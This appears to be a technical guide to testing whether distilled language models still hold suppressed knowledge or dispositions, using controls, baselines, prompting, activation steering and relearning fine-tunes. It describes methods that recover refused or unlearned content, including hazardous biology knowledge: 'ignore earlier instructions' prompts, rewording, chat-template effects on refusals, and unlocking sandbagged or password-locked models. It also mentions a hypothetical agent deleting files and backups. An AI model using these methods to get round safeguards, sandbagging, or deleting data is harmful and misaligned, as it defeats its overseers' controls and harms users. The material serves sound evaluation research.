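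The teacher after suppression is a better control. Lee and colleagues tried several unlearning methods on small models that could do arithmetic, aiming to suppress multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on that material in a random direction. MaxEnt left 1.3% accuracy on the unwanted operations and 80% on the others, compared with 6.8% and 62% for RMU. The MaxEnt model would make the better control, since it suppresses the behaviour more completely and keeps more of the other arithmetic. These methods also needed few labels, covering less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

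The Deep Ignorance suite includes a ready-made control for relearning tests. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which trains small additional weights to redirect a model's activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. Its WMDP-Bio scores fell to about the level of the filtered models. But when the team fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, its biology knowledge soon returned, while the filtered models' scores stayed low. A tester can try a relearning test on the circuit-broken model and a filtered one before applying it to a student.

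The closest control to a real student is one deliberately started from weights that hold the behaviour. Lee and colleagues made such a student by training a model that had the behaviour to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on it. The two were then almost indistinguishable until they were retrained on the behaviour. If the student under test is smaller than its teacher, the tester first has to train the behaviour into a model of the student's size, then distil a clean teacher into that model.

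If a test fails to detect the behaviour in a control model known to be suppressing it, the test cannot show that a student has lost it. For example, if 200 steps of fine-tuning fail to bring the behaviour back in the control, the same failure in the student is not evidence that the behaviour is gone. The tester then has to strengthen the test and repeat it on all the models.

The suppression method may have removed the behaviour from the control instead of hiding it. To rule this out, the tester can train a control to show the behaviour only after a secret trigger. If the control responds to the trigger with the behaviour, the tester knows it is still there and can check whether the test detects it without the trigger.

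Circuit breaking is easy to undo, so a test that passes this check may still miss suppression that is harder to undo. Lee and colleagues' noised copies could provide a series of increasingly difficult controls, because copies with more noise were generally slower to relearn. A tester could report the highest noise level at which the test still distinguishes a control from the baseline.

### Filters that remove too little or too much

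Even with a good positive control, a poor baseline can hide suppression. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared 1.8-billion-parameter models, none of them distilled. They fine-tuned each one on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Compared with a model suppressed with RMU, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens, and a model trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. A tester who had only the document-filtered baseline might easily have dismissed the suppressed model's small advantage as noise.

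The two baselines differ because removing documents leaves medical phrases in texts on other subjects, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from English pages with occasional French phrases. Rathi and Radford estimate that document filtering hurt their largest model's performance on medical text as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute would, and token removal as much as a cut of more than 7,000-fold. The difference between filters was smaller in Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-parameter models, where the token-filtered version needed 2.16 times as much fine-tuning as the document-filtered one.

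Labelling errors also let relevant text through. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier still disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. When they added errors at random, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Some text may help a model learn a capability without containing any of the knowledge the filter targets, so even a perfect classifier of medical content would leave it in.

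All these leaks make the baseline learn the behaviour too quickly, so a student that has only suppressed the behaviour may seem to learn it no faster than a model that never had it. Filtering too much has the opposite effect. A baseline with no knowledge of chemistry may learn biology slowly, and a student with ordinary knowledge of chemistry would then seem to have suppressed knowledge of biology, even if it had none.

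*Beyond Data Filtering* handles this uncertainty with two baselines trained on Wikipedia, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry or earth science. If the student resembles both, or is clearly faster than both, the choice of filter matters little. If comparisons with the two baselines lead to different conclusions, the tester has to decide which neighbouring subjects the student is supposed to know.

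The baseline should also not have been trained to resist fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to train a model not to predict medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model then needed about 20 times as many medical tokens as a model pretrained on filtered data to match the performance of one pretrained on unfiltered data. Compared with such a baseline, even a student that had never been exposed to the behaviour could seem to have a large head start in learning it.

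### Matching size, training and seeds

The baseline should have the same architecture and number of parameters as the student, but matching the amount of training is harder. In their language experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a baseline on the English alone, so the baseline had half as much training in total. In the arithmetic experiment, they replaced the arithmetic problems removed from the baseline's training data with more English text. Replacing the removed data is usually better, because a model with less training may be slower to learn anything.

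To check the match, the tester can fine-tune both models on an unrelated task. If the student learns that task faster too, its head start on the target behaviour may reflect better general training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two 3-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on filtered data. After the same fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well each model's ranking of proteins correlated with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the subject of the filter, the unfiltered model's correlation was 0.063 higher (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.097). On other proteins, it was only 0.010 higher and the interval included zero, so the advantage was largely confined to viral proteins.

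The tester also needs several baselines, because models trained in the same way with different random seeds can behave very differently, as the students in the agent experiments did. If the student is no different from a never-trained model, it still has a one-in-two chance of relearning faster than a single baseline, and a one-in-four chance of relearning faster than each of three. Reducing that chance to one in 20 by ranking alone would take 19 baselines. With fewer, the student's lead has to be large compared with the spread among the baselines to be convincing.

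Repeating only the final fine-tuning doesn't measure how much models trained the same way differ by chance. Glarou and Jaggi averaged three fine-tuning runs for their main results but pretrained each model only once, so their averages don't measure this for filtered models. For a clean teacher's student, the tester can repeat the distillation, which takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining.

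### Students too small to show the behaviour

A student may fail a test because it is too small for the task, regardless of what its teacher passed on. Rathi and Radford tried testing models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters on medical multiple-choice questions, but even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the scores to show whether filtering had worked. A tester who saw only the filtered models' low scores might have attributed them to the filtering.

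To check whether the student is too small to learn the behaviour, the tester trains a model of the same size directly on it. If that model can learn the behaviour, size alone doesn't explain the student's failure. If it can't, the tester should not apply the student's result to larger students of the same teacher, which may inherit more, as they did in the backdoor experiments of Mansurov and colleagues.

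A more sensitive measure than accuracy may also help. Because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance, Glarou and Jaggi used the loss on the correct answer, which falls as a model gives that answer more probability. Even in a model with 113 million parameters, filtering raised this loss by 1.39 on medical questions and only 0.03 on general ones.

### When no never-trained baseline can be built

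Often the tester has only the finished student and can't retrain anything. When testing for knowledge of an event with a known date, the tester may be able to use an older model of similar size as a baseline if its training data ended before the event. The older model also differs from the student in other ways, so the comparison is rough and the unrelated fine-tuning check becomes more important.

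A developer who can repeat the distillation can run a better comparison by writing a list of fictional facts, training the teacher on a random half of them, and distilling it by the usual recipe. The developer then measures how fast the student learns each half, using the untaught half as the baseline. Both halves are learned by the same student, so size, training and seed are matched. If the student learns the taught facts faster, the recipe passes on hidden knowledge. If it doesn't, the recipe probably removes knowledge of that kind, but the student may still hold knowledge that its starting checkpoint learned in pretraining.

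The developer can also train smaller filtered and unfiltered versions, at a size they can afford, and repeat the distillation with each. Extrapolating the results to larger models is risky because Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, and Glarou and Jaggi warn that the trends they found may not continue beyond 1 billion parameters.

If the tester can't get a baseline model that was never trained on the behaviour, they can still compare the student with models known to be suppressing it. If the behaviour is much harder to bring back in the student than in those models, the student probably retains less of it, but the tester can't conclude that it retains none. They can report only that the behaviour did not return in the student within the test budget, under tests that did bring it back in the named positive controls.

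## Trying to draw the behaviour out with prompts and other inputs

Once the comparison models are ready, the tester can try to elicit the behaviour, first by changing the student's inputs and then, if necessary, by changing its internal activations.

If some input makes the student show the behaviour clearly more often than the never-trained baseline does, the student has not lost the behaviour. If none of the inputs tried does this, the tester knows only that those inputs failed to draw it out. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible inputs.

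A success counts only if the tester has searched just as hard on the baseline. Suppose a model guesses at random on 50 four-option questions. It will average 25%, but the best of 500 prompts will score roughly 45% by luck. For both models, the tester should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on new ones. The tester should also run the same prompts on a positive control.

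The table lists the methods roughly from cheapest to most costly.

| Method | What it can reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, or another question format | Suppression tied to the phrasing used in training | Ordinary use of the model |
| New context, language or input channel | Suppression tied to one setting | Ordinary use of the model |
| Other chat templates and system prompts | Behaviour tied to the format of the training data | Control over the full text the model receives |
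| Worked examples in the prompt | Knowledge or ability that the model doesn't use unprompted | Ordinary use of the model, with room for long prompts |
| Suspected triggers | Backdoors | Ordinary use of the model, and preferably the training record |
| Optimised inputs | Behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody would think of writing | Usually the weights or output probabilities |
| Activation steering | Behaviour that the weights still support but training has blocked | The weights, and examples of the model in an unblocked state |

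### Rewording, formats and input channels

One of the easiest tests to run is to tell the model to ignore earlier instructions. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) tried this on a distilled student in *DUET*. Their teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a prefix instructing it to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student started from the same weights but had no prefix. It learned to match the teacher's logits for the 1,000 most likely tokens at the start of each answer, using 100 questions about the books and 100 on other subjects.

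The team then asked 500 questions about the books and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer.

| Model | Ordinary question | With an instruction to ignore earlier instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Original model with the prefix (teacher) | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| Distilled student | 5.98 | 7.27 |

Cancelling the prefix restored nearly everything in the teacher because its weights had never changed. The student had no prefix to cancel, so its low score shows that its refusals no longer depend on a prompt someone could remove. The score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the student started with weights that held it and its training targeted only the first token of each answer.

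Other inputs were more successful. Zhong and colleagues rewrote 100 questions as academic enquiries or requests for help with fan fiction, and sampled ten answers to each. A language-model judge found the target information in 35.62% of the student's answers. The comparison did not include a baseline model that had never been trained on this information, so some of these answers may come from guesswork or hints in the rewritten questions. The team also did not test relearning, so it is unknown how quickly the student would recover the rest.

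The question format matters too. When the team rewrote questions as passages for the model to continue, the student scored 7.14 and the original model scored 26.48. A student trained on material in that format scored 1.58. A tester who knows the format of the training data should therefore also test in other formats and languages.

If the model accepts images, the tester should also try image inputs. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried to build a similar teacher from a model that could recall private facts about people when shown an image. Written instructions to withhold the facts reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones only from 0.571 to 0.458 at best, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the image still prompted the model to reveal them. Disturbing the image as well reduced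 the overlap to 0.109. But on multiple-choice questions, accuracy was still 35.0% with both the instructions and the disturbed image, compared with 14.2% with the disturbed image alone. These figures are for prompted teachers, but a distilled student could vary between formats in the same way.

### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues found that the template used in distillation affects how much a student's refusals weaken (*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, 2026). They started with small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests, and distilled larger models into them using the harmless Dolly instructions. The training combined ordinary text loss with logit distillation.

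They tried every combination of templates for two of the model families. The table gives the share of harmful requests each student complied with on a standard benchmark, HarmBench for Llama and SORRY-Bench for Gemma. All the tests used the chat template.

| Teacher's template | Student's template | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | Before distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
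| Plain text | Plain text | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain text | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain text | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their figures suggest that the combination of teacher and student templates matters more. Using the chat template for both models did the most damage, while using it for only one made little difference. The Llama student also lost much of its tendency to refuse when both models used plain text.

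The template used in the test can also change the verdict. With the chat template, the Llama student distilled on plain text complied with 29.8% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 12.2% for the original model. Without the template, the student complied with 33.3% and the original with 35.4%. The student would therefore seem to have lost much of its refusal behaviour if tested only with the chat template, but none if tested only without it. Testers should try several templates and always compare the student with the original under the same one.

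A change of system prompt can also hide a behaviour. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, cite a finding by Nief and colleagues that subliminal learning disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, and animal preferences then passed to Llama students that had shown almost no sign of them under the usual method. The tester should find out the exact system prompt the developer used in distillation and include it among the test conditions.

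### Worked examples in the prompt

The tester can also put several solved examples before the real question. These show the student what kind of answer to give, and may draw out an ability it doesn't otherwise use. But the examples may also teach the behaviour to a model that never had it.

Suppose a teacher can write in an invented cipher, but its student encodes none of 200 test sentences correctly. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the student gets 60 right. If the baseline gets 56 right with the same examples, the difference is well within chance, and both models probably learned the cipher from the prompt. If the baseline gets only 6 right, the examples alone are unlikely to explain the student's score.

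The student might be better than the baseline at learning from examples in general. To check this, the tester repeats the comparison with a second cipher that neither the teacher nor the student was trained on. If the student's lead is just as large there, the first result is weak evidence about what it inherited. It also helps to start with one or two examples and add more gradually, because with many examples both models may score near 100%, hiding the difference between them.

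When a prompt includes worked examples, tests of knowledge are easier to interpret than tests of dispositions. Examples giving the founding years of other organisations show the student the format without revealing when the World Health Organization was founded, so they can't have taught it that year. Worked examples are much less useful for testing a disposition, because they amount to an instruction to show the behaviour being tested.

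If the interface allows it, the tester can also write the first few words of the answer and let the model continue. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses this method, called prefilling, because it needs no examples or training and partly recovers suppressed abilities. Prefilling would be a natural test for the DUET student, whose training targeted only the first token of the answer. The baseline should get the same opening words, since they may give away part of the answer.

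### Triggers and optimised inputs

If the training record suggests a backdoor, the tester should first try the kinds of trigger that most often survived distillation in the experiments described earlier.

When the tester doesn't know what might trigger the behaviour, a program can search for an input that makes it more probable. Some programs use the student's gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the output. Others have a second language model propose and revise prompts, so they need only the student's replies.

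But given enough freedom, such a search may find a string that makes almost any model output "1948", whether or not the model contains any knowledge of what happened that year. To avoid this, Che and colleagues searched for inputs that would work for any question in the subject. A single string can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so if it raises the score on new ones, the knowledge probably came from the model. The tester should also run the same search on the baseline, because an optimised input may only make a model better at following the question format.

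### Finding a trait nobody has named

All these methods require the tester to know what behaviour to look for. Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE for cases where the distillation data may carry a trait that nobody has identified. It searches for a system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data:

best prompt = the prompt s that minimises the average of −log p(answer | question, s)

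If the teacher wrote the data under a hidden system prompt, that prompt gives the lowest possible average loss, assuming unlimited data. As in sequence distillation, the average loss equals a fixed quantity plus the KL divergence from the teacher, and this divergence is zero when the prompt being tested is the same as the hidden one.

Searching all possible prompts is impossible, so SALVE approximates the answer. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and trains them on the data, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt in words. Because the model's response is often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, generating 64 candidates in each round and keeping the four that best fit a sample of the data.

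Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences generated by Qwen teachers with system prompts to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE, which converts trained vectors into words, recovered a prompt containing the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that works the same way did so in 7 runs, and seven other search methods did so in none.

SALVE also recovered the right animal from data that had barely changed the preferences of Llama students. It therefore detects what the data contain, so the tester still has to check whether the student picked it up. A recovered prompt is best used as a list of behaviours to test for. It may include invented details; one prompt recovered from data selected to encourage flattery also described a judgmental attitude to carbohydrates.

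The data may still carry a trait even if SALVE finds nothing. SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by steering its activations instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search tried a prompt that mentioned the right animal but rejected it, possibly because a more generic prompt fitted the data better.

Hu and colleagues also suggest using the search to find a prompt that describes the difference between two models, though they leave this to future work. A tester who has the student but not its training data could collect the student's answers to varied questions, then search for a system prompt that makes the starting checkpoint answer the same way.

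### Steering the activations

If inputs fail to draw the behaviour out and the tester has the weights, the tester can next try changing the model's activations while it runs. Researchers usually test this on password-locked models, which they train to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. These models resemble the trigger-based positive controls described earlier, but they are not distilled students.

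Hofstätter and colleagues reported in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities from such models, while steering by adding a vector to the activations failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, obtained a different result by setting the activations to a chosen value instead of adding to them:

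new activations = h − (h · v)v + t × v

Here h is the model's activations at some layer. The unit vector v points from the average activations when the model is locked to the average when it is unlocked. The formula replaces the component of h along v with t, the average value of that component when the model is unlocked.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the team raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until it reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way to 68, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to 0 recovered only 26% of the accuracy lost to the lock. Adding a vector may well have failed in the earlier study because it left the activations below a similar threshold.

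Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on new multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. Changing the activations in a random direction recovered almost nothing, and the method did not harm the unlocked models. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

However, the tester needs examples of the model in its unlocked state, which normally means knowing the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* uses prefilled answers instead. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples can be enough, and they don't have to be about the target subject. Le and colleagues found the direction v with school science questions, then used it to recover hidden knowledge of dangerous biology and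 hacking. But a direction taken from models that underperformed because of a prompt did not work on models fine-tuned to underperform.

A distilled student may have no unlocked state to copy, especially if nobody trained it to hide anything. The method also failed on models with circuit breaking, which disrupted the activations again in later layers, so a tester who uses a circuit-broken model as a positive control will probably need a different test. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that someone who understands how a lock works could deliberately train models whose hidden abilities are harder to recover.

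### How much input-based tests miss

Che and colleagues measured how much a tester might miss by testing only with inputs. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, none of them distilled, trained with various unlearning methods to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. They tried to recover the knowledge with five input-based methods and six that changed the models' activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and the best version from each of four unlearning methods.

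| Model | No elicitation | Best input-based method | Best method that changed activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On the circuit-broken model, the best of the five input-based methods raised the score by only two points, so a tester who stopped there would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. A short fine-tuning run restored most of that knowledge. TAR resisted better, but it badly damaged the model's general ability, and the model often had trouble producing fluent text.

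The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input-based method on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private input-based attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The attack recovered more than fine-tuning on the other five, so testing with inputs is still worthwhile when a tester can fine-tune the student. The study had no baseline model that had never been trained on the behaviour, so some of the gain from fine-tuning could be new learning. But new learning is unlikely to explain increases of 30 to 47 points, because the runs used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

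## Running a relearning test

If elicitation doesn't bring out the behaviour, the tester fine-tunes the student and the comparison models and records how quickly each one starts to show it. Most of the work goes into making sure that a rising score reflects something the student already had.

Researchers developed relearning tests mainly on models that had gone through unlearning. Most of the findings below about data, settings and pitfalls come from such models, so a tester who applies them to a distilled student assumes that they carry over.

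### The procedure

1. Choose the fine-tuning data, and a separate set of test questions that never appears in it.
2. Choose the settings to try. These should include four or five learning rates (the size of each weight update) and at least two optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates).
3. Run every combination on the student, the never-trained baselines and the positive control, using the same data and several random seeds.
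4. Score each model before training and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. Measure general ability at the same points.
5. Discard the runs that ruin a model's general ability. For each model, plot the highest remaining score at each number of steps.
6. Check that the positive control's curve rises clearly above the baseline's. If it doesn't, strengthen the attack and start again. If it does, compare the student's curve with both.

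Step 5 uses the best attack for each model at each number of training steps. A high learning rate may recover the most after ten steps and then damage the model, while a lower one does better after a thousand. Using a single rate would therefore understate how much of the behaviour someone could recover.

Keeping the best of many runs favours lucky ones, as it does with prompts. Deeb and Roger, for example, tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the highest score. To limit the effect of luck, the tester should choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another.

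### Target, related and unrelated data

| Fine-tuning data | What a rise in the score may mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the target behaviour | Recovery or fresh teaching | Any model may learn an easy behaviour in a few steps |
| Related examples | Recovery, if the baseline doesn't rise too | The wrong kind of related example may recover nothing |
| Unrelated examples | Recovery, or repair of general damage | Often too weak to bring the behaviour back |
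| Some facts, with a test on other, independent facts | Recovery | Works only for facts that nobody could guess |

Training on examples of the target behaviour is a strong attack, but the result is hard to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights so that it no longer completed a phrase with a secret. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which weights had been edited. But a model that had never known the secret might learn one short string just as quickly.

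The researchers then trained the edited model for 50 steps on background text that did not contain the secret. The model's probability of producing the secret stayed below 0.0026, while that of a randomly initialised network stayed below 0.016. A tester who had tried only this text would have found no sign of the secret, even though a probe could still read it from the edited model's activations.

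Related examples fall between these extremes, and their form matters as much as their subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts about fictional authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on examples about the same topic recovered nothing, however long it lasted, while training on examples with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few updates. If a student no longer gives the founding year of the World Health Organization, the sentence "The International Committee of the Red Cross was founded in 1863" is therefore probably better training data than a paragraph about vaccination.

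In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) took models from 12 unlearning methods and fine-tuned each one either for 100 steps on the biology text it was supposed to have forgotten or for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Training on the biology text restored more of the biology knowledge, although the unrelated runs used 20 times as many examples.

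The ranking of the methods could also depend on the kind of data used. NPO, which trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer, resisted retraining on the biology text better than RMU did, but on multiple-choice questions it resisted retraining on the unrelated tasks less well. A tester who uses only one kind of data could therefore misjudge which of two students is safer.

### Recovery from retained data alone

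Unrelated data can't teach the behaviour, so if training on it still raises the score, either the model already had the knowledge or its general ability improved.

The image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, described earlier, had been made to forget aeroplane pictures that made up 1% of the training images. Fine-tuning on the other 99% raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier stayed at 50%.

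The effect was somewhat weaker when the team replaced the retained images with test images that the classifiers had never trained on, so familiar data may work better than new data of the same kind. For a distilled student, the closest equivalent is a sample of its distillation data, or of its starting checkpoint's pretraining data, with anything related to the target removed. Both are worth trying, because further training on the distillation data might reinforce whatever suppressed the behaviour.

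However, a negative result from retained data is only weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. Language models often recover little of a suppressed behaviour from such data, and two models suppressed with the same method can respond very differently.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning without teaching the model the test answers. They collected major twentieth-century events with their years and divided them into five groups of 157 questions. After applying an unlearning method to all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth.

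Because the dates are independent, the retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold dates but can't supply those in the fifth group. Any that return must have been in the weights already. Using these questions and two other sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger calculated:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

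Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. The rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that left general performance nearly intact. The team had unlearned the facts as plain text and retrained on multiple-choice questions, so the recovery did not depend on using the same format for both. Training on the whole question, the answer's letter and the answer's text recovered more than training on the letter alone.

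On multiple-choice questions, even a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, guessing will score about 25%, giving a rate of 31%. The never-trained baseline is a better zero point.

The facts in the two sets also have to be independent of each other. To check this, the tester fine-tunes a never-trained model on the first set and confirms that it doesn't improve on the second. Deeb and Roger did this with invented people and random birth years, and their highest accuracy was 31.2%. Some of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing may be luck, because a guessing model's score on 157 questions typically varies by about 3.5 points and the procedure keeps the best score.

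With a distilled student, the tester should also confirm that the teacher knew both the retraining facts and the held-out facts, and that the student fails on both. Otherwise the held-out facts might never have reached the student, while the retraining facts did.

The method could miss facts that a model hides separately, since retraining it on some would not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by teaching it random birthdays and then training it to hide only some of them. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on part of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The method detected the hidden birthdays in that case, but Deeb and Roger still expect it to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of its weights.

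How the model learned the facts also matters. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, close to what guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining, which makes them easier to remove. So if a developer plants fictional facts in a teacher and finds no trace of them in the student, that result may not apply to what the teacher learned in pretraining.

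### Adapting the test to a disposition

A disposition, like a capability, has no independent parts that a tester can hold out of the fine-tuning data. For example, a student fine-tuned to delete user accounts when its instructions are ambiguous may also start deleting files and backups, even if its teacher never had that tendency.

The tester can still train on one kind of situation and test on others, as long as they use the baseline to choose the amount of training. They fine-tune the baseline on more and more examples of deleting accounts, and find the largest number that leaves its behaviour with files and backups unchanged. They then fine-tune the student on that number of examples.

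For example, suppose the baseline and the student both delete files first in 2% of test tasks, and each is then trained on the same eight examples. If the student's rate rises to 30% while the baseline's stays at 2%, the student was probably already inclined to delete files. If both rates rise to about 30%, the examples taught the behaviour to both models. If even one example changes the baseline's rate, the smallest possible amount of training is already too much, and the tester can only compare how fast the two models change.

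As in the agent experiments, the baseline should usually be the student of a format-matched clean teacher, and the tester should run several seeds. Because this version extends a method designed for facts, the tester should try it on a positive control before trusting a negative result.

### Learning rates, optimisers and training length

A poor choice of settings can make a suppressed behaviour seem absent. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied the attack on 1-billion-parameter Llama models that had gone through unlearning on TOFU. Their measure, extraction strength, is one minus the fraction of an answer that the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. It is near 0 when the model can't reproduce the answer and 1 when the model can reproduce all of it without being given any part.

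The table shows extraction strength after one epoch of training (a single pass through the data) on a mixture of forgotten and retained facts. The baseline never saw the forgotten facts in its original training. The paper's own method produces the pruned model by deleting weights that matter more for the forgotten facts than for other facts.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Baseline | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
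|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adafactor, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
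| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

At the lowest learning rate, the RMU model barely differed from the baseline. Doubling the rate raised its extraction strength to 0.461. The RMU model recovered most at a rate of 0.00002 and the other three models at 0.00005, so no single rate would have produced the strongest attack on every model.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered almost nothing from any model. Adafactor badly damaged them all, cutting the baseline's general-ability score from 0.593 to 0.297 and the pruned model's from 0.405 to 0.108. Either optimiser might still work for relearning at a different learning rate, because Chen and colleagues ran both at only one, and SGD often needs a higher rate than AdamW. Useful learning rates differ greatly between optimisers, so the tester should sweep the rate separately for each. For example, the highest rate that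 Deeb and Roger used with another optimiser, Lion, was 0.0000032, lower than any in the table.

The choice of training data made a similar difference. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model reached an extraction strength of 0.039 after training on retained facts and 0.038 after training on forgotten facts, but 0.461 after training on both. The mixture was also the strongest attack on the other unlearned models. It may have beaten forgotten facts alone partly because training lasted longer, since one pass through the forgotten facts took only about 50 steps. A different RMU model in the same study rose from 0.056 to 0.291 after training on retained facts alone.

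With enough training, every method gave way. The next table follows the mixed attack at a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Epochs | Baseline | RMU | NPO | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After ten epochs, the baseline had also learned many of the answers, since the training data contained them. A short relearning attack can fail to reveal a suppressed behaviour, but the longer the attack trains on examples of the target behaviour, the more it measures what the student learned from those examples. The tester can address both problems by plotting the whole relearning curve and training the baseline for as long as the student.

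A wide sweep matters most if the student may resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested an existing model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. With enough learning rates and epochs, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Training only a small set of added weights is also worth trying, because TAR, another tamper-resistance method, is vulnerable to that.

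Testing five learning rates, two optimisers and three seeds takes 30 runs per model, or 90 runs for a student, one baseline and one positive control. Chen and colleagues' shortest attack took about 30 minutes on one graphics card for a 1-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the whole test would take about 45 hours, and longer with more baselines or several kinds of data.

### Measuring recovery

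The simplest measure is the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen score. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used it on speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, much like a child adopted abroad. When trained on the first language again, these models reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps than models that had never been exposed to it. This advantage is known as savings.

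The threshold has to be above every model's starting score and low enough for the baseline to reach. If the baseline never reaches it, the tester can report only that the baseline needs more steps than were tried.

Another measure is the model's score after a fixed amount of training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used an attack with 50 documents, five epochs and one learning rate. Comparing many models this way takes little compute, but the researchers claim only to rank them, because a stronger attack would recover more from each one.

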